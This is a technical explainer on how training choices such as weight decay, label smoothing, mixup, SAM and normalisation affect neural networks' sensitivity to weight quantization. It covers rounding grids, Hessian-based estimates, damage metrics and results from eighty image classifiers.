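# How training choices affect a neural network's sensitivity to weight quantization

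## What rounding does to a trained network and how the change is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. During training, each weight usually takes up 16 or 32 bits of memory. Weight quantization replaces these precise numbers with values from a small set, so that each weight needs only 8 bits, 4 bits, or fewer. The saving matters most for large models. The 175 billion weights of the language model GPT-3 take up 326 gigabytes at 16 bits each (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, *GPTQ*, 2022) and would take up about a quarter of that at 4 bits.

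Rounding changes nearly every weight a little, which changes what the network computes. Some networks keep almost all of their accuracy, while others that were just as accurate beforehand lose much of it or fail outright. Part of the difference comes from the rounding method, and part comes from the recipe that produced the network: the architecture, the training data and any artificial variation of it (augmentation), the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes, the size of its steps, and regularisation, meaning any pressure during training towards smaller or simpler weights. Comparing recipes requires choosing a rounding method and a way to measure the damage, and either choice can change the result.

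### The grid and its step

Uniform quantization, the commonest scheme according to Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, places the permitted values at equal distances from one another. Its symmetric form, the usual choice for weights, centres them on zero. The procedure starts with the choice of a step s, the distance between neighbouring values. Dividing a weight w by s and rounding the result gives an integer. If that integer lies beyond the available range, the nearest end of the range takes its place, which engineers call clipping. The computer stores the integer and multiplies it by s whenever the network needs the weight. In one line:

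ŵ = s · clip(round(w / s), −n, n)

With b bits, n is 2^(b−1) − 1, or 127 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. A signed 4-bit integer can also take the value −8. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) calls the range that includes this extra value the "full range" and the one that leaves it out, to stay symmetric around zero, the "restricted range". The examples below use the restricted range, −7 to 7.

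Inside the range, the rounding error is at most half a step. A smaller step reduces this error but also shortens the range, so more weights are clipped. The simplest rule avoids clipping by setting s = max|w| / n, which extends the grid to the largest weight. However, one unusually large weight, an outlier, then makes the grid coarser for every weight that shares its step.

If the largest weight in a group of 4-bit weights is 0.7, the step is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. Adding a single weight of 2.1 to the group increases the step to 0.3.

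| Original weight | Rounded with step 0.1 | Error | Rounded with step 0.3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.00 | 0.6 | −0.10 |
| 0.32 | 0.3 | −0.02 | 0.3 | −0.02 |
| −0.13 | −0.1 | +0.03 | 0.0 | +0.13 |
| 0.04 | 0.0 | −0.04 | 0.0 | −0.04 |

An individual weight may still round with little error, as 0.32 does here, but the average squared error grows sharply. An error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2 has mean zero and variance s²/12. The variance is about 0.00083 for a step of 0.1 and 0.0075 for a step of 0.3. The outlier itself has no rounding error, but it triples the step and so makes the error variance nine times larger.

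Clipping the largest weight avoids widening the step for all the others. If the step stays at 0.1 and the weight of 2.1 is clipped to 0.7, that weight has an error of 1.4, or 1.96 when squared, while every other weight avoids an extra mean squared error of 0.0067. Clipping therefore reduces the total squared error when more than about 300 weights share the step. Many quantizers search for the range with the smallest total squared error instead of using the largest weight to set it.

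The number of weights that share a step is also a choice. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for a whole weight matrix, per-channel quantization uses one for all the weights that feed a given output, and group quantization uses one for a short run of neighbouring weights, often 128 of them. Finer scales confine the damage from an outlier to its own channel or group, but take some extra storage. At low precision the effect can be large. Nagel and colleagues rounded the weights of ResNet18, a small image classifier with 69.68% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, to 4 bits and left everything else in full precision. With a single scale per tensor stretched to the largest weight, accuracy fell to 0.12%, about chance level for a thousand classes. A better choice of range raised it to 18.82%, separate scales per channel to 44.49%, and the two together to 54.67%. The trained network was the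 same throughout, so a claim that one training recipe yields a more sensitive network than another applies only to the quantizer used, and a finer quantizer may shrink the gap or remove it.

### What gets rounded, and when

A network computes intermediate values, called activations, from each input. Hardware can save further time if these also have few bits. W4A8 means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. "Weight-only" quantization leaves the activations in high precision.

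A very large activation matters more when activations are rounded along with the weights. Suppose a layer's 8-bit activations share one scale and the largest is 1.27, so that the step is 0.01. A single activation of 127 raises the step to 1, and every activation smaller than 0.5 in magnitude becomes zero. Weight-only quantization leaves activations unrounded, so a large activation doesn't reduce the precision of the others, though it still multiplies the rounding error in the weights it is applied to. Language models are the best-known case. Frantar and colleagues recount that outliers in a few activation dimensions broke an earlier scheme that rounded both weights and activations, while their own experiments rounded only weights and did not have to deal with the outliers. Studies of training recipes differ in whether they round activations, and a recipe that reduces activation outliers may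 appear to make a large difference under W8A8 and almost none under weight-only rounding.

Weight rounding causes more of the error in some cases, and activation rounding in others. *SignRoundV2* (2025), a method for rounding language models to very few bits, builds on earlier findings that activation rounding often causes most of the degradation. In ResNet18, weight rounding did more damage under the crudest settings. Accuracy was 18.82% with 4-bit activations and full-precision weights, but 0.12% with 4-bit weights and full-precision activations. To find the larger source of error in a particular network, the white paper recommends restoring the weights to high precision while the activations stay coarse, then doing the opposite.

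Rounding can happen after training or during it. Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a finished network without further training, sometimes with the help of a small calibration set of sample inputs. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding in the forward pass, the computation from input to output, so that the weights adapt to it. Because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, QAT needs a substitute gradient to learn. PTQ is better suited to studying how an ordinary training recipe affects sensitivity, because it keeps the recipe and the rounding separate.

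Two PTQ methods appear often in the literature. Round-to-nearest independently moves each weight to the closest grid value. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in turn and, after each rounding, adjusts the unrounded weights so that the layer's output on the calibration inputs changes as little as possible.

### How the loss responds

Write δ for the list of all rounding errors, one per weight. If the errors are small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in loss:

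L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each diagonal entry of H gives the curvature along a single weight, and each off-diagonal entry measures how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2020), in *Up or Down?*, used this expansion to study whether to round each weight up or down.

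At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero and the first term drops out. The second can be averaged if one makes assumptions about the errors. *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) states the customary ones: each error is uniform on its interval, independent of the others, and clipping is negligible. Then the average of δᵢδⱼ is zero for two different weights and s²/12 for a weight with itself. Only the diagonal of H survives:

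average rise in loss ≈ ½ · (s²/12) · (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + …) = (s²/24) · trace(H)

The trace is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its principal directions. If groups have different steps, each contributes its s² times its part of the trace. In the worked example, the outlier multiplies the predicted rise in loss by nine. Going from 4 bits to 3 reduces the number of positive levels from seven to three, so the step grows by a factor of 7/3 and the predicted rise by a factor of 5.4. At higher precision, the factor for each bit removed approaches four.

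*Towards the Limit of Network Quantization* (2016) proposed weighting rounding errors by curvature, using the Hessian, to approximate the damage they do to a network at a local minimum. *Q-PACE* (Volkova, Ansaripour and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by adding random noise to one layer at a time and measuring the rise in loss. This gave a curvature coefficient for each layer without computing the Hessian, which has far too many entries to store for a large model. In language models of 500 million parameters trained with simulated low precision, the sum of each layer's squared error times its coefficient correlated at 0.98 with the final test loss. The comparison covered different ways of distributing bits within one kind of model, so it supports using the estimate to decide which layers need precision, but it is only indirect evidence about whether the estimate can rank two networks trained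 with different recipes.

### What training can change

Training can change either of the two factors in the estimate. If it produces weights without extreme values, the step is smaller, which reduces the rounding errors. Training can also end in a region where the loss curves gently, as measured by the Hessian, so that errors of a given size raise the loss less. Researchers call such a region flat and its opposite sharp. Besides the trace, they often report the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most.

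Weight decay is the most familiar tool for limiting the size of weights. At every training step it multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one, so a weight stays large only if the gradient keeps pushing it up. The learning rate, which scales the training steps, more plausibly affects curvature. Most recipes change it on a schedule. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually along half a cosine wave from its peak almost to zero. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises it briefly, holds it constant for most of training and then lowers it in a short final phase. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) hypothesises that training enters sharper regions as the rate falls.

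The two factors are not independent, so measuring only one can mislead. Many networks contain layers whose weights can be shrunk without changing the network's function. With the common activation function ReLU, which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, halving the weights and offsets of one layer and doubling the weights of the next leaves every output the same. The halved layer then has half the quantization step, and therefore a quarter of the error variance. But the loss now reacts twice as strongly to a given change in those weights, so its second derivatives with respect to them are four times larger, and the product of the two factors is unchanged. Neither smaller weights nor a smaller trace is therefore evidence of robustness by itself. Robustness depends on the curvature relative to the errors that the quantizer actually makes. Weight decay can help if it narrows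 the gap between the largest weights and the typical ones, but if it merely rescales a layer whose scale was arbitrary, the smaller step brings no benefit.

### Where the estimate fails

The expansion assumes small errors, but low-bit rounding can produce large ones. In the example with a step of 0.3, every weight between −0.15 and 0.15 becomes zero. Each of these errors is the negative of the original weight, so the errors are not uniform and depend on what the network learned. *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* (2025) points out a related limit of the usual gradient and Hessian measures. They are computed only from the weights before rounding, so they describe the loss near those weights and can miss how it behaves at the rounded weights.

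The gradient term can also matter, because training of large language models usually stops well before an exact minimum. If the rounding errors have mean zero, g·δ averages to zero over many hypothetical roundings, but a quantizer produces only one rounding, for which the term can be positive or negative. *SignRoundV2* drops the assumption that the gradient vanishes, arguing that it fails when quantization causes a large loss.

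The independence assumption is the most fragile. Nagel and colleagues showed this in 2020 with an example of two weights, with diagonal curvatures of 1 and an off-diagonal entry of 0.5. For errors of size e, δᵀHδ is 3e² when the signs match and e² when they differ, but the trace formula gives the average, 2e², in both cases. They then rounded only the first layer of ResNet18 to 4 bits in 100 random ways, using the same grid each time. Round-to-nearest gave 52.29% accuracy. The random roundings averaged 52.06%, with a standard deviation of 5.52 points; 48 of them beat round-to-nearest, and the best reached 63.06%. Rounding every weight up, or every weight down, gave 0.10%. The step and the Hessian were identical in all these cases, so the differences in accuracy came entirely from the pattern of the errors.

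The full expression ½ δᵀHδ did better than its shortcut and correlated clearly with accuracy across the 100 random roundings, even at 4 bits. GPTQ's advantage comes from the off-diagonal terms, which it uses to make later errors compensate for earlier ones. (s²/24) · trace(H) is therefore an estimate for round-to-nearest with moderate steps. With GPTQ, a training recipe that leaves a high trace may do less harm than the formula predicts if the errors can cancel. The formula does not cover rounded activations, because their errors change with every input.

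### The same weight error in trained and untrained models

*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, September 2026) cleanly separates the size of the rounding error from the network's response to it by rounding both pretrained language models and randomly initialised copies of the same architectures. The study applied round-to-nearest to the weight matrices inside the models' blocks and did not round the activations. It used NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format with unevenly spaced levels (0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6), which are multiplied by one scale shared by 16 neighbouring weights and another for the whole matrix.

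The relative error in each weight matrix was nearly the same everywhere, averaging between 9.47% and 9.50% in six pretrained models and 9.51% in their random counterparts. Yet rounding affected the random models more, so closeness to the original weights does not explain why quantization works. A language model of this type passes a vector, the hidden state, through a chain of blocks, each of which adds an update to it. After the last of the 64 blocks of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, rounding had changed the hidden state 5.5 times as much in the random model as in the pretrained one, and 6.7 times as much relative to the hidden state's length. For OLMo3-7B, a smaller open model, the factors were 20.2 in absolute terms and 3.7 in relative terms. These two factors differ because the random and pretrained models' hidden states have different lengths, which makes the relative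 factor the safer one to compare.

The explanation lies in how errors from successive blocks combine. If a block inherits an error a and its update adds a new error u, the squared length of their sum is |a|² + |u|² + 2a·u. In the random model the last term was close to zero, so the errors accumulated like unrelated noise. In the pretrained model it was mostly negative, so new errors tended to point against inherited ones. Over the first 48 blocks, this cancelled 50.2% of what the blocks' own errors would have added. To test whether the opposition mattered, Chen and colleagues turned each new error in blocks 17 to 48 at right angles to the inherited one while keeping its length the same. The final relative error rose by a factor of 2.94. When they instead reversed the new error wherever it had opposed the inherited one, the final relative error rose by a factor of 8.41. Almost all of the cancellation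 came from the blocks' response to a disturbed input, and hardly any came directly from the altered weights.

These interventions are good evidence that pretraining builds up a tolerance for disturbance that the weight error does not measure. But they compare a pretrained network with a random one, which is useless for any task. Two well-trained networks from different recipes might not differ in the same way or by nearly as much. Chen and colleagues leave open what in training produces the cancellation, but suggest the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches of examples, as one possible cause.

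### Measuring the damage

The most common measure is the accuracy drop, which is the original network's accuracy minus that of its rounded copy, in percentage points. Some studies divide this drop by the original error rate. For language-model benchmarks, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compute (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (1 − accuracy before). The division matters when networks start at different accuracies. A two-point drop is 20% of the original error rate if accuracy starts at 90%, but 5% if it starts at 60%.

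Accuracy can also miss changes that cancel out. Let a be the number of inputs whose answer goes from right to wrong after rounding, b the number that go from wrong to right, and c the number that go from one wrong answer to another. The accuracy drop depends only on a − b, while the number of disagreements, inputs on which the two copies answer differently, is a + b + c. Suppose two classifiers each get 900 of 1,000 images right before rounding. For the first, a, b and c are 30, 28 and 12, so accuracy drops by 0.2 points with 70 disagreements. For the second, they are 12, 2 and 4, so accuracy drops by 1.0 point with 18 disagreements. The first classifier is more robust as measured by accuracy, even though rounding changes nearly four times as many of its answers.

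In language models answering multiple-choice questions, a and b are often nearly equal, even though a good network has more right answers than wrong ones. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) attributes this to differences in margin, the gap in score between the top option and the runner-up. Right answers tend to have wide margins, so few of them change. Wrong answers have narrow margins and change more often, and with four options a changed wrong answer has roughly a one-in-three chance, or somewhat better, of becoming right.

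The second-order estimate leaves out margins. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score the answers of other language models, and treated rounding as random noise added to the margin. The chance of a flip then depends only on the margin divided by the typical size of the noise. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of flips occurred where that ratio was below two. One reward model changed 2.68% of its decisions while its accuracy fell by 0.34 points, which was not statistically significant. A recipe that widens margins can therefore reduce flips even if the weight errors and their effect on the scores stay the same.

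Disagreement counts need their own baseline. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that accuracy-preserving 8-bit conversions of image classifiers still changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions. Repeating a conversion with a different draw of 256 calibration images produced copies that disagreed with each other about as often. A difference of one percentage point between two recipes therefore means little unless it exceeds both this variation and the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

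For language models most studies use the loss itself, averaged over tokens (words or pieces of words), or its exponential, which goes by the name of perplexity. The relative loss rise is loss after rounding divided by loss before, minus one. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues prefer it to the plain difference because a given reduction in loss costs more training the lower the loss already is. The results of Chen and colleagues for Qwen3-32B show how far the measures can part company even for a single model:

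| Text | Rise in loss | Relative rise | Top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.019 | 0.7% | 10.7% |
| WikiText (encyclopaedia articles) | 0.034 | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.040 | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Rounding raised the loss most on the mathematics text but changed the fewest predictions there. The same rounding lowered average accuracy across six benchmarks by only 0.43 points. Most of the drop came from one benchmark, and the rounded copy scored slightly higher on two others.

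Another weakness of all measures of change is that a network can score well on them because it was worse before rounding. Suppose rounding raises one language model's loss from 3.00 to 3.03 (1%) and another's from 2.80 to 2.90 (3.6%). The second degrades more but is still the better model to use. With fewer bits, the order may reverse. If the losses rise to 3.15 for the first model and 3.22 for the second, the first is better. This situation is common because a language model part-way through training, before its learning rate has fallen, typically has a higher loss and degrades less than the finished model. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore plot the loss after rounding against the loss before it, so that training recipes can be compared where their full-precision losses are equal.

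## Eighty image classifiers trained with different regularisation, augmentation and normalisation

The most direct way to learn how a training recipe affects a network's sensitivity to weight rounding is to train one architecture many times, changing a single setting each time, and round every copy in the same way. Kim and Kratsios (2026), in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, trained 80 image classifiers along these lines. Their main interest was a new measure of how smoothly a network responds to disturbances of different sizes, and they used the classifiers mostly to study noisy images. They also recorded each network's accuracy after weight rounding and the curvature of its loss, so the recipes can be compared on both.

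### The networks and the recipes

The classifiers form four pools. Two contain ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The other two pools use only CIFAR-10. One contains WRN-28-10 networks, which are convolutional like ResNet-18 but much wider. The other contains ViT-S/4 networks, small vision transformers that split each image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and relate the patches to one another.

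The baseline recipe for the convolutional networks used stochastic gradient descent for 200 passes through the data, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and followed a cosine schedule, a weight decay of 0.0005, and random crops and mirror images as augmentation. The transformer baseline used the AdamW optimiser, 300 passes, heavier augmentation and stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen blocks during training. Some variants removed weight decay, removed stochastic depth, or tripled the learning rate to 0.3.

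Label smoothing changes the training target, which usually assigns a probability of 1 to the labelled class and 0 to the rest. With a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the labelled class falls to about 0.9 and the other classes share the remainder, so pushing the network's confidence towards certainty no longer reduces the loss.

Mixup trains on blends of examples. It picks two images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, draws a random number λ between 0 and 1, and forms

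x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

The number λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Kim and Kratsios used α = 0.2, as did *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier collection of training refinements. At this value about two thirds of the draws lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most blends consist largely of one image.

GroupNorm is an alternative to batch normalisation, the standard way of keeping activations in a steady range. Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It computes both over the current batch during training and uses stored averages after training. GroupNorm computes them separately for each image, over groups of channels, so it doesn't store averages.

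The Jacobian penalty acts on the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the input pixels. It adds a cost for large derivatives, which discourages outputs that change quickly when the image does. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains for a low loss at the worst nearby point in weight space. Roughness Source Control (RSC), the method that Kim and Kratsios propose, works on the margin m, the score of the right class minus that of its strongest rival. It moves an image x twice by the same distance r in a random direction u and penalises the square of

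[m(x + 2ru) − 2m(x + ru) + m(x)] / r.

This is zero if the margin changes at a constant rate and large if it bends.

After training, Kim and Kratsios rounded the weights of all convolutional and linear layers to 8, 6 and 4 bits, using round-to-nearest with a separate scale for each output channel. They did not round activations or train the networks further. Their tables for the four pools list only the 4-bit accuracies. The step at 6 bits is 7/31 of its 4-bit size, so by the second-order estimate the rise in loss is about 20 times smaller than at 4 bits, and at 8 bits it is more than 300 times smaller. Differences between recipes that are hard to detect at 4 bits would probably disappear at 6 or 8 bits.

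### Accuracy lost at 4 bits

Kim and Kratsios trained most ResNet-18 recipes with three random seeds and the WRN and ViT recipes with two. They report the mean accuracy before and after rounding, each with half the range across seeds. They do not report the spread of the drop, but if the half-range is h₁ before rounding and h₂ after, the half-range of the drop lies between |h₁ − h₂| and h₁ + h₂. It is near the lower limit if the best run before rounding is also the best run afterwards. The table gives the mean drop in percentage points, with these limits in brackets.

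| Recipe | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ViT-S/4, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.43 (0.12–0.18) | 0.96 (0.04–0.34) | 0.17 (0.07–0.15) | 0.46 (0.04–0.48) |
| No weight decay | 0.98 (0.16–0.90) | – | 0.24 (0.04–0.06) | – |
| Label smoothing | 0.30 (0.15–0.19) | 0.90 (0.45–0.81) | 0.33 (0.01–0.05) | 0.28 (0.10–0.18) |
| Mixup | 0.49 (0.03–0.27) | 1.42 (0.03–0.37) | 0.26 (0.04–0.10) | 0.47 (0.02–1.98) |
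| SAM | 0.42 (0.04–0.06) | 0.98 (0.02–0.20) | 0.22 (0.01–0.03) | 0.18 (0.08–1.56) |
| RSC | 0.26 (0.00–0.14) | 1.01 (0.24–1.02) | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.32 (0.13–0.27) |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.27 (0.10–0.20) | 1.40 (0.31–0.51) | – | – |
| GroupNorm | 0.21 (0.06–0.28) | – | – | – |
| Learning rate 0.3 | 0.63 (0.04–0.22) | – | – | – |
| No stochastic depth | – | – | – | 0.18 (0.21–0.25) |

All the accuracy drops are small. Each CIFAR test set has 10,000 images, so a drop of 0.43 points means 43 fewer correct answers. Architecture and task matter about as much as the recipe. Under the same baseline recipe, the wide network loses less than half as much accuracy as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 loses more than twice as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

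For choosing a network to deploy, accuracy before rounding matters more than the drop. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 with GroupNorm has the smallest drop of the replicated recipes, but it starts at 94.30% and ends at 94.09%, below the baseline's 94.88%. The network without weight decay starts at 92.47%, nearly three points behind the baseline, so its larger drop is a minor part of its disadvantage. But rounding changes the order of some recipes that start with similar accuracy. In the ResNet-18 pool on CIFAR-10, the baseline leads RSC 95.31% to 95.30% before rounding and trails it 94.88% to 95.04% afterwards. On CIFAR-100, mixup leads SAM 79.24% to 78.97% before rounding and trails it 77.82% to 77.99% afterwards.

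### Differences that exceed the variation between runs

In the worst case, where the spread of each drop is at its upper limit, no difference in the two ResNet-18 pools is reliable. Even the mean of 0.98 for the network without weight decay could be due to a single bad run.

That reading is too pessimistic, because the same networks were measured before and after rounding. In the ViT pool, for example, the two mixup runs have accuracies of 88.68% and 90.68% before rounding, and 88.23% and 90.19% after it. If the runs had switched order, one network would have lost 2.45 points and the other would have gained 1.51, which is implausible when 4-bit rounding lowers accuracy by a mean of 0.47 points. Where seeds differ a lot in accuracy, the difference almost certainly persists after rounding, so the lower limit is the better guide.

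With spreads near the lower limit, the ResNet-18 drops are clearly larger than the baseline without weight decay on CIFAR-10 (0.98 points against 0.43) and with mixup on CIFAR-100 (1.42 against 0.96). The differences for label smoothing, GroupNorm, the Jacobian penalty, RSC and the higher learning rate on CIFAR-10 are 0.13 to 0.22 points, about the size of the baseline's own spread. SAM's drop is about the same as the baseline's in both ResNet-18 pools. Two single runs with a stronger SAM setting had drops of 0.22 and 0.35 points, but a single run gives no estimate of spread.

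The wide networks vary less from run to run, so smaller differences show up. RSC loses almost nothing there (96.12% before, 96.11% after), and both of its runs have smaller drops than every run with label smoothing, mixup, SAM or no weight decay, however the before and after accuracies are paired. Label smoothing also has a larger drop than SAM in every run. But two runs per recipe are weak evidence. Even if two recipes do not differ, there is a one in three chance that both runs of one, whichever it is, will have larger drops than both runs of the other. With three runs each, the chance is one in ten. The tables also contain many pairs to compare, which makes it more likely that some will differ this way by chance.

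The finite test set also adds noise. Suppose rounding the weights changes whether 150 of the 10,000 images are classified correctly, with each equally likely to change in either direction. The net change then has a standard deviation of about 12 images, or 0.12 percentage points. Averaging over seeds reduces this noise, but a difference of 0.1 points between two recipes is still weak evidence that they differ in sensitivity.

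An effect that repeats across pools is better evidence, but few do. Label smoothing has a smaller drop than the baseline in three pools and a larger one in the fourth. RSC has a smaller drop in every pool except CIFAR-100. Mixup has a larger drop in all four, but the difference is 0.09 points or less outside CIFAR-100. An earlier comparison, *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022), found that mixup made accuracy more stable under quantization in 8 of 15 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

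Removing weight decay more than doubles the accuracy drop in ResNet-18 but adds only 0.07 points in the wide network. Part of the ResNet-18 result may reflect a higher error rate before rounding. As a share of that original error rate, the drop is 13.0% without weight decay and 9.2% with it, a much smaller gap than in raw points. In the wide network, the relative drop is slightly smaller without weight decay (4.0%) than with it (4.5%). The evidence that weight decay protects against rounding therefore comes from three runs of one small architecture, measured in one way.

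### Low curvature with a large drop

If curvature determined sensitivity, the training recipe that ends in the flattest region should lose the least from quantization. Kim and Kratsios estimated the Hessian's dominant eigenvalue, the one with the largest magnitude, on 2,048 training images. They used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it converges to the direction of strongest curvature. The results for the two pools that include a network trained without weight decay are as follows.

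| Recipe | ResNet-18 eigenvalue | ResNet-18 drop | WRN eigenvalue | WRN drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 0.94 ± 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.83 ± 0.63 | 0.24 |
| SAM | 3.03 ± 0.99 | 0.42 | 1.76 ± 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Baseline | 14.30 ± 12.80 | 0.43 | 9.71 ± 4.97 | 0.17 |
| Label smoothing | 27.16 ± 2.96 | 0.30 | 93.42 ± 2.43 | 0.33 |
| RSC | 41.38 ± 42.48 | 0.26 | 8.35 ± 3.64 | 0.01 |
| Mixup | 301.80 ± 6.69 | 0.49 | 298.31 ± 71.37 | 0.26 |

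In ResNet-18, the network trained without weight decay has the lowest eigenvalue and the largest drop. The network trained with mixup has an eigenvalue about 320 times higher and half the drop. The difference between these two recipes is far larger than the variation between seeds, but the eigenvalues for the baseline and RSC vary too much to rank those recipes.

The mismatch extends beyond two recipes. Across the nine ResNet-18 recipes on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between mean eigenvalue and mean drop is −0.20. It is 0.14 on CIFAR-100, 0.43 for the wide networks and 0.35 for the transformers, and with six recipes in each of these pools, none of the values is distinguishable from zero. The second-order estimate uses the Hessian's trace, and the largest eigenvalue is only one term in that trace, so a loose relation would be unsurprising. But a flat network that loses twice as much as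 the baseline needs a more specific explanation.

Earlier papers also found low curvature in networks trained without weight decay. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, trained several architectures with and without L2 regularisation, which is equivalent to weight decay for plain gradient descent. For a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the largest eigenvalue was almost 30 times smaller without regularisation, while validation accuracy was more than five points lower. Those figures were measured with batch normalisation using the current batch's statistics. With stored statistics, as at deployment, the eigenvalue was nearly 1,000 times smaller without regularisation. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, likewise found that ResNet-18 without weight decay reached near-zero training loss and vanishing sharpness. Both papers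 studied how well networks perform on new images, and neither rounded any weights. Their findings support two candidate explanations for the low eigenvalue, one based on the scale of the weights and the other on the confidence of the predictions. Applying either to the rounding results is an inference, since Kim and Kratsios did not test them.

### The scale of the weights

Batch normalisation makes the scale of the preceding layer arbitrary, much as ReLU does for a pair of neighbouring layers. If every weight w in a layer becomes αw, for some positive α, the layer's outputs grow by α, and so do their mean and standard deviation. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes α again. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the network computes the same function, so for every w

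L(αw) = L(w).

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives α∇L(αw) = ∇L(w), and differentiating again gives α²H(αw) = H(w), or

H(αw) = H(w) / α².

The region around the larger weights therefore looks flatter by a factor of α². This also holds with stored statistics if they come from the rescaled layer.

The quantizer cancels this apparent advantage. The largest weight in each channel grows by α, so the step s becomes αs. Dividing αw by αs gives the same number as dividing w by s, so every weight rounds to the same integer. The rounded layer is exactly α times the old rounded layer, and normalisation removes the factor as before. In the second-order estimate, s² grows by α² while the trace shrinks by α²:

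(α²s² / 24) · trace(H) / α² = (s² / 24) · trace(H).

The rounded network makes the same predictions as before, so its accuracy is unchanged. Two networks can therefore differ in raw curvature by any factor and still lose exactly the same amount of accuracy. Raw curvature cannot be used to rank training recipes unless the weights are on comparable scales.

Weight decay changes the scale in practice. Setting the derivative of L(αw) with respect to α to zero at α = 1 gives w·∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is always at right angles to the weights of a normalised layer. By Pythagoras, a plain gradient step of size η changes the squared length of the weight vector from |w|² to |w|² + η²|∇L|², which is never a decrease. Without weight decay nothing pulls the weights back, so they keep growing. (Momentum, which both baselines used in some form, complicates the arithmetic but not the general tendency.)

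The baseline's mean eigenvalue is 15 times that of the network without weight decay in ResNet-18 and 12 times in the wide network. If scale alone explained these differences, the weights without decay would be about 3.9 and 3.4 times as large as the baseline's. These ratios are plausible, and anyone with the checkpoints could measure them.

Granziol objected to rescaling arguments of this kind because a suitable rescaling can also change the size and direction of the gradient at will, yet gradient descent works well. Nobody rescales a network halfway through training, so it is unclear whether being able to do so matters in practice. The objection somewhat weakens the claim that curvature is meaningless in principle. It is less convincing here, because recipes with and without weight decay can arrive at different scales without anyone rescaling anything. The rescaling argument covers only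 layers that feed into normalisation, which excludes the final layer of a ResNet, and with GroupNorm, channels in the same group must share one α. It also cannot by itself explain mixup's eigenvalue of 302, since the mixup networks had the same weight decay as the baseline.

### Very confident predictions

The other candidate explanation concerns the loss function. A classifier produces a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities p. The training loss for one image is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class. Its Hessian with respect to the weights splits into two parts:

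H = JᵀCJ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ.

Here J holds the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights, y is the target, and C is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. In a problem with two classes, C reduces to the single number p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and close to zero when the network is nearly certain. If the prediction is also correct, pₖ − yₖ is close to zero, and so are both parts of the Hessian. MacDonald and colleagues use this decomposition to explain why weight decay leads to sharper minima. Weight decay stops the weights from growing without limit, so the loss on the training images never gets close enough to zero for its curvature to disappear.

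A network's confidence can change without changing its predictions. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a margin of 3, so that p = 0.953 and p(1 − p) = 0.045. Doubling the final layer's weights and offsets doubles the margin to 6, which gives p = 0.9975 and p(1 − p) = 0.0025. The curvature with respect to the final layer's weights is then 18 times smaller. For earlier layers it is about 4.6 times smaller, because the scores now respond twice as strongly to those weights. Every image keeps the same predicted class, and rounding lowers accuracy by the same amount in both networks, because doubling the final layer also doubles its rounding step and therefore every rounded score.

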